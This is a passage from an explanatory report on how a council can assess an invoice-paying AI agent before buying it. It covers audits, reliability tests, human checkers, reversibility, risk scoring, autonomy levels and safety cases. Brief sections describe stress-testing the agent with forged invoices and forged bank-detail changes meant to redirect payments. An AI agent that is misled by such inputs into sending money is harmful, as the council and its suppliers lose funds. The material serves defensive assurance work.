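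ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside auditor checks that the company has procedures for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and monitoring its systems. The certificate covers those procedures, so a company that follows them could record that its agent misreads one invoice in fifty, decide that this is acceptable, and keep its certificate.

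Both documents have some value. If the seller's security is weak, a thief could get into the council's bank connection however well the agent reads invoices, and a SOC 2 auditor might catch that weakness. But neither auditor would normally send the agent a forged invoice or check whether the bank would release a payment no clerk had approved. The auditors also examine the seller's organisation, while the threshold, credentials and approval settings are in the council's installation.

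The council can learn more from the full SOC 2 report than from the logo on a website. It should check that the report covers the agent, because a Type 2 report for 2025 can't cover a payment feature launched in March 2026. The report may also list controls that the seller expects its customers to operate, such as restricting what each account can do. After a loss, the seller could cite that list to argue that the council failed to limit the agent's access.

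*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the combination of terms in GSA's clause: notice of a model change, access to the new model, and tests that the buyer runs. Zava doesn't assume that a private company has GSA's bargaining power, but a buyer could reasonably ask for these terms when a contract comes up for renewal.

For the council, this might mean two weeks with the new model before the seller retires the old one. If the council tested the new model on 200 old invoices, it would expect about one mistake at the agent's usual error rate of 0.5%. A test this small would show if the new model were much worse, but would probably miss a doubling of the error rate. The council could learn more in the same two weeks by including the cases most likely to cost it money, such as duplicate bills and altered bank details.

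## What a buyer needs to know about an agent

None of these rules or certificates contains a full set of questions for the council to ask the seller. The council can derive most of them from the loss formula, whose inputs are the number of actions (N), the chance that an action is wrong (p), the share of errors that a check stops (d) and the average loss from an error that gets through (L).

For N and L, the council needs a list of the actions the agent can take and the permissions behind them. It also needs an estimate of what a mistake in each action would cost, and to know whether anyone could undo it. For p, it needs the complete agent's error rate on invoices like its own, because a model's score on a public test leaves out the seller's prompts, tools and software. For d, it needs to know how many errors its approval steps stop.

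Those figures can be wrong or go out of date, so the council needs six more items. The operating conditions show where the error rate applies, and logs let the council measure it again after the purchase. Stop controls limit how often the agent can repeat a mistake. Incidents at other customers reveal losses too rare to turn up in a test. With notice of updates, the council knows when to test again. The contract determines who pays for damage.

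| Item | Evidence that counts | Who has it | How the council can check | What the seller may keep confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and permissions | Full list of tools, account rights and default settings | Seller for the product, council for its own accounts | Try each action in a test copy with the agent's credentials | Source code |
| Error rate | Results for the complete agent, with the number and type of cases | Seller for its own tests, council for its own invoices | Run old invoices through the agent | Prompts, model settings |
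| Approval steps | Share of planted errors that people stop, and the time they spend | Mostly the council | Plant bad invoices | Other customers' names |
| Severity and reversibility | Cost of a mistake in each action, and the steps and time needed to undo it | Council, its bank and the seller | Rehearse undoing each action | Very little |
| Operating conditions | Kinds of case the seller tested and excluded | Seller | Compare them with last year's invoices | Other customers' documents |
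| Logs | Sample showing every action, approver and time | Seller, unless the council keeps copies | Trace one payment from email to bank | Wording of internal prompts |
| Stop controls | Demonstration during a live run | Both | Stop the agent halfway through a test batch | Nothing |
| Incidents | Number, size and cause, with the number of actions taken | Seller | Call other customers, and put the figures in the contract | Customers' names, unfixed security flaws |
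| Updates | Notice period and a description of each change | Seller | Rerun the same tests | Plans for future products |
| Who pays | Contract terms and insurance | Both | Have a lawyer read the caps and exclusions | Terms with other customers |

Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on an enterprise platform as a joint product of the platform's provider and the business using it. Neither can fully see what the other contributes, so neither could complete this list alone.

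Sellers can reasonably keep some information secret. One told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wouldn't put its methods on a public form because "that's our edge". Prompts and fine-tuning techniques are plausible trade secrets, but a seller can disclose its count of wrong payments without revealing its methods. If a seller worries about public records requests, the council's auditor could read a detailed test report on the seller's screen, provided the council's lawyers agree that this is legal.

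### Testing the complete agent

An overall accuracy figure can hide whether an agent's errors are predictable, which is what matters most to the council. Suppose two agents each process 90% of invoices correctly. One fails on all handwritten invoices and no others, so the council can send those to a clerk. The other fails at random, so somebody has to check every invoice.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agent's tools fail. If a share s of the runs on a task succeed, their consistency score for that task is (2s − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so a buyer needs to see accuracy as well as consistency.

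The 15 models tested often failed to repeat a success. Most performed well when tools broke, but many did worse when the request was reworded. In simulated airline customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. That result comes from only 26 tasks and relies on an AI judge, and developers have since released stronger models, so the council should use the method without relying on the numbers.

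Two recent benchmarks contain good ideas for an invoice test. In one task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), the agent has to match six supplier invoices to purchase orders and goods receipts, and post only the ones that match in full. While the agent works, a receipt changes to exclude rejected goods, so one invoice no longer matches. The accounting system returns "submitted" for the first posting, and the agent has to check the ledger to see what happened. The agent passes only if it posted exactly the right invoices, regardless of what it reports.

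*AppSci-Bench* (2026) scores invoice-screening agents on 60 invoices they haven't seen, and counts missed faults separately from overall accuracy. This matters because faults are rare. If three of the 60 invoices were bad, an agent that flagged nothing would be 95% accurate while missing every fault.

A convincing test needs more invoices than a sales demonstration uses. If an agent makes no mistakes on n invoices, the council can be 95% confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the agent would have to process 600 invoices without an error, or about six weeks' worth. After a flawless demonstration on 20 invoices, the error rate could still be almost 14%.

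The council should test the agent on its own invoices. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a strict rule that evidence from one deployment never counts towards another. A buyer can be a little less strict and use a neighbouring council's results to help eliminate weak products, but it should still test the finalist itself. The test should also cover the whole run, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends. An agent might pay the right amount after opening payroll files it had no reason to read, and a tester who looked only at the payment would miss that.

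### Measuring checks and consequences

The council can measure d with the planted invoices suggested earlier. *EduPanel* (2026) used the same method with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they seemed to recognise a bad rating, they rarely revised their own ratings.

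The design would transfer well to checking invoices, though that is quite unlike checking video ratings. The council should count the bad payments that the clerk stops, because doubting a payment saves no money if it still goes out. It should also count false alarms, since a clerk who wrongly held 10% of good payments would delay about 500 a year.

Some sellers may offer a second AI model as the checker. In an experiment from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked for a wrong figure in a draft. It caught none of the errors without lookups, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The experiment used only 25 faulty drafts at each setting, but the differences are large. "AI-verified payments" could describe any of those settings, so the council should ask which records the checker consults for each payment.

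Reversibility is hard to rate. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' tools into five reversibility classes, R0 to R4. A coauthor reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches, and agreed with the draft classification on 75 of the 148 he rated. For a browser search tool, the AI suggested the lowest class because it missed an option for writing a file. He left two tools unrated because he lacked information. One of them sets up payment recipients on Stripe, a payments service, a task much like changing a supplier's bank details. Because the review relied on one person with AI help, it can't show how often independent raters would agree. The council would learn more from trying to reverse a payment than from the word "reversible" in a brochure. It could send a small payment to a cooperative supplier's account, try to recall it, and record how long that takes.

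A buyer also needs to rehearse stopping the agent. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but on some enterprise platforms the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. If the council's post room used the same platform, stopping a bad payment run could also stop mail processing. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell whether customers could monitor individual runs.

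Incident reports are useful only if the buyer also knows how much the agent has been used. Suppose one seller reports four duplicate payments in 1.2 million and another reports two in 10,000. The first has twice as many incidents but a rate 60 times lower. A seller may also report no incidents because it has no customers.

### ARC's twelve scores

ARC, a framework by Liu and colleagues, is one of several existing methods that would organise parts of this information. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions of risk. An agent is low-risk if every score is 1, medium-risk if its highest score is 2, and high-risk if any score is 3 or it is at autonomy level 5.

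Liu and colleagues also average the scores and put an agent in the medium tier if its average is 1.5 or more. This rule never changes the result, because an agent can't average 1.5 without at least one score of 2, which already makes it medium-risk.

One of their worked cases is a transaction agent, which handles purchases and payments. The table compares their scores for it with reasonable scores for the council's agent as originally planned.

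| Dimension | What scores 3 | ARC's transaction agent | Council's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No real-time oversight | 2 | 2 |
| Decision scope | Decisions for the whole organisation | 1 | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Continuous feedback loops | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | Full authority to execute transactions | 1 | 3 |
| System reach | Outside systems, such as a bank | 1 | 3 |
| Blast radius | Harm to the whole organisation or the public | 1 | 2 |
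| Persistence | Long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Irreversible or cascading effects | 1 | 3 |
| Control authority | Directs many other agents | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Regulated or highly valuable data | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | Combines data across sessions | 1 | 1 |
| Data egress | Several tools or external routes out | 1 | 2 |
| Total (average) | | 15 (1.25) | 24 (2.00) |
| Tier | | Medium | High |

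The scores for ARC's own example are hard to reconcile with its rubric. The example gets a 1 for action authority, which means an agent can only read or advise, and a 1 for reversibility, which means people can fully undo what it does. Neither score fits an agent that executes payments. Raising only the action authority score to 3 would move the example into the high tier.

Liu and colleagues present the scores as illustrations and acknowledge that assessors may interpret the rubric differently. They don't test whether independent assessors agree or whether high-tier agents lose more money. All seven of their example agents fall in the medium or high tier, including a tool that only autocompletes code, so the low tier may rarely be useful.

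ARC is still a good checklist for noticing that an agent needs attention, but it is less helpful for deciding what to change. If a clerk took over all changes of bank details, the council's agent would be much safer, but it would stay in the high tier because it could still send money. Liu and colleagues would defend this, since they believe no number of low scores should offset a high one. That rule is sensible for choosing which agents to review, but the council can't use it to check whether its fix worked.

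### Authority for one kind of action at a time

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) is a table for security teams that has a row for each workflow instead of one grade for the whole agent. Each row records how independently the agent may take each kind of action, who answers for it, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what harm remains possible, which events reopen the decision, and when the row expires. Zeltser notes that the matrix would also suit an agent that pays invoices.

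In a summary for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, Zeltser sorts an agent's actions into five classes: read, write, send, spend and delete. The agent can have a different autonomy level for each class.

| Level | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work |
| Advisory | The agent recommends, and a person acts |
| Supervised | The agent acts after a person approves |
| Conditional | The agent acts within limits, and a person handles exceptions |
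| Independent | The agent acts, and a person audits afterwards |

Zeltser's example is an agent that removes phishing emails. It can read every mailbox safely, but a wrong deletion might permanently destroy a legitimate message. If the agent moves suspicious messages to a recoverable quarantine instead, the security team can let it handle routine removals alone. For the council, the equivalent would be holding payments overnight before the bank releases them.

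The matrix has two weaknesses as a purchasing document. "Spend" covers both a $50 payment and a $50,000 one, so the council would have to split that class by amount. The matrix also records where a person can intervene but not how many errors that person stops, so a row could look complete even if d was close to zero.

The case for the matrix rests on established security practice, such as access reviews and exceptions that expire. No published trial seems to compare organisations that use it with ones that don't. There is evidence that many organisations lack any such record. In a SANS survey that Zeltser cites, 39% of organisations used generative AI for security work informally, with no policy.

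### Safety cases as purchase evidence

Safety cases, which inspired the proposed autonomy case, are structured arguments that can include evidence as well as decisions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and other industries later adopted them.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The council's seller might claim that a forged email can't redirect a supplier's payments. The argument would be that the agent can only propose new bank details and that a clerk phones the supplier before entering them. The evidence would be the agent's account rights and the results of a test with forged requests.

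A good case also records what could defeat each claim. Here, a fraudster might have changed the supplier's phone number a month before changing the bank account. The worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes such "defeaters" for a fictional company's coding agent. The company is still deciding whether to fund more work, so the case sets out which controls and evidence it would need before deployment. The council is in the same position before it signs, because the agent isn't connected to its bank yet.

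*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about robots, recommends that the main claim in such a case specify the model version, tasks, tools, operating conditions and authority. It also recommends that the case list the changes that require new evidence. This is difficult for agents because, as Lee and colleagues point out, another company may update the underlying model without the system's owner controlling or even knowing about it, so a finished case can suddenly become outdated.

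England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried safety cases on a large scale. The manufacturer of a digital health product must produce one, which it can reuse for every customer. Each organisation that deploys the product must produce another for its own setting. A buyer can ask for the manufacturer's documentation and should receive it, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* This division of work would suit the council and its seller well.

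In practice, most of the documents don't exist or nobody can find them. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations for *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025). Only 17.3% of the deployments with usable answers had both safety cases, and about 70% had neither. The standards were mandatory, but no central body checked whether organisations followed them.

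The study counted documents and didn't compare harm to patients, so it can't show whether safety cases work. But it shows that a requirement can go unmet even in hospitals, where the stakes are obvious. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that focus groups still wanted to keep the standards mandatory, with stronger compliance checks, better coverage of AI and requirements that vary with risk.

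### The invoice agent on one page

The council could combine Zeltser's rows with the measured quantities in the loss formula. In the earlier example, the agent made 25 wrong payments a year, which would cost $250,000 if nobody stopped them. Suppose ten of those payments, of $9,000 each, go to fraudsters because two requests to change bank details were forged. Another 12 cost $300 each on average, and the last three cost about $52,000 each.

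The page below uses these invented figures. Mistakes in reading or matching that lead to a wrong payment appear only in the payment rows.

| Action | Times a year | Errors before any check | Average loss | Can anyone undo it? | Check (errors stopped) | Autonomy allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice | 5,000 | 100 | $5 of staff time | Yes, by rereading it | Software checks the totals (90%) | Independent |
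| Match to order | 5,000 | 50 | $20 of staff time | Yes, by correcting the ledger | Clerk handles mismatches (60%) | Conditional |
| Change bank details | 100 | 2 | $45,000 | Rarely, once money has left | Clerk phones the supplier (95%) | Advisory |
| Pay up to $1,000 | 4,000 | 12 | $300 | Sometimes | None before payment | Conditional |
| Pay more than $1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | $52,000 | Sometimes | Clerk approves at the bank (80%) | Supervised |

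| Other information | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release, model, prompts and tools that the council tested |
| Test result | Two wrong payments in 600 old invoices (95% interval: 0.04% to 1.2%) |
| Operating conditions | Typed invoices with a purchase order; a clerk handles all others |
| Human help | Seller's staff read unclear scans but can't see bank details |
| Logs | Every action, approver and time; the council keeps its own copy |
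| Stop control | Finance manager cancels the agent's bank access; two minutes in a rehearsal |
| Incidents | Four duplicate payments in 1.2 million, across 31 customers |
| Updates | 14 days' notice, with the new version available for testing |
| Who pays | Seller, up to $100,000, if a payment breaks an agreed limit; otherwise the council |
| Autonomy level | 4 (approver) on the user-role scheme |
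| Owner and expiry | Finance director; 12 months, or sooner if the model, tools or limits change |

The right degree of autonomy differs from row to row. The agent can read invoices alone because a misreading is easy to fix before the invoice is paid. It shouldn't change bank details, but it can draft the change for a clerk, who should phone the supplier and enter the new account. At 20 minutes a week, those calls would cost about $700 a year and prevent about $85,000 in losses.

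Small and larger payments need separate rows. If a clerk spent five minutes on each of the 4,000 small payments, the work would cost about $13,000 a year and save less than $3,000. Spending five minutes on each of the 1,000 larger payments would cost about $3,300 a year and save roughly $125,000.

In total, wrong payments would cost the council about $39,000 a year, compared with $50,000 when a clerk approved every payment and nobody phoned suppliers. Checking would cost about $4,000 instead of $17,000. The council could therefore give the agent more freedom overall and still lose less money, because the clerk would work where mistakes are expensive.

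These savings depend on the invented figures, which fraudsters could change. If they learned about the $1,000 limit, they might send dozens of small fake invoices. An agent might also split a large bill into instalments to get it paid. The council should apply the limit to each supplier's weekly total, cap all unapproved payments for the day, and have the bank enforce both. An auditor could check a sample of small payments each month and lower the limit if errors increased.

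### Why the level keeps a line

An autonomy level is worth the one line it takes up on this page. A councillor with two minutes to read can see from it that the agent acts without approval most of the time. It also makes some contradictions easy to spot, such as a brochure that advertises level 5 for an agent that needs a clerk to approve every large payment.

The level can help the council decide how much evidence to demand. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for more autonomous agents, because an unreliable assistant may still be useful if somebody reviews its work. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) similarly suggests asking which level a task deserves and what checks would justify that level. Osmani is writing for software engineers, whose automated tests catch many mistakes before they matter, but pairing a level with a check makes sense for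 payments too.

The entry has to name the scheme and should come after the table of actions. Level 4 fits the revised agent better than the original, but the council found that out only by deciding what the agent may do in each row.

### When a page is too much

The strongest objection to all this is the cost. Suppose testing the agent and completing the page takes 60 hours of staff time, or $2,400 at $40 an hour. That's worth spending on an agent that could lose $250,000 a year, but not on the post room's letter-sorting agent, whose mistakes cost about $2,000 a year in total.

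Long forms may also get poor answers and go unread. Of the 21 FactSheets without performance results in Kuehnert and colleagues' study, 18 named a measure but gave no number for it. The council can reduce this problem by dropping any question whose answer wouldn't change a permission, a limit, the contract or the decision to buy. It should also reject vague answers like "high accuracy".

A demanding form can make sellers more guarded. One agency employee told Kuehnert and colleagues that a seller had tried to answer properly because it knew the questions weren't a "gotcha". The council could therefore let finalists correct and expand their answers before it scores them, then put the final answers in the contract.

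Small buyers often have nobody who can judge a test report. They could share the work, since the list of permissions, the stop controls and the incident counts are much the same for every customer. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments exchange their experiences as buyers, and Lee and colleagues propose a registry of checked safety cases that agencies could consult. Each buyer would still need its own error rate and approval settings. A small town could roughly estimate both by running the agent for a month without permission to pay, while staff handled the invoices as usual and compared the results.

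For low-stakes purchases, five questions and a short trial should be enough:

1. What can the agent send, spend, change or delete without asking anyone?
2. What is the most it could cost us before somebody noticed, and what outside the agent enforces that limit?
3. How do we stop it and undo its last action?
4. How will we hear about updates, and can we refuse new features?
5. Who pays if it makes a mistake?

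The trial could use 20 of the buyer's own cases, including a few difficult ones. It would rule out only plainly unsuitable agents, which is acceptable if mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct.

A purchase is low-stakes if the answer to the second question is small, perhaps under $1,000, and the agent can't affect anyone's rights or expose sensitive data. The product's price is a poor guide to the stakes, since a free agent with access to the council's bank account needs the full page, while a $20,000 tool that only suggests meeting times may not. If the post room's letters included court papers, the council could have a person remove those first and use the short list for the rest.
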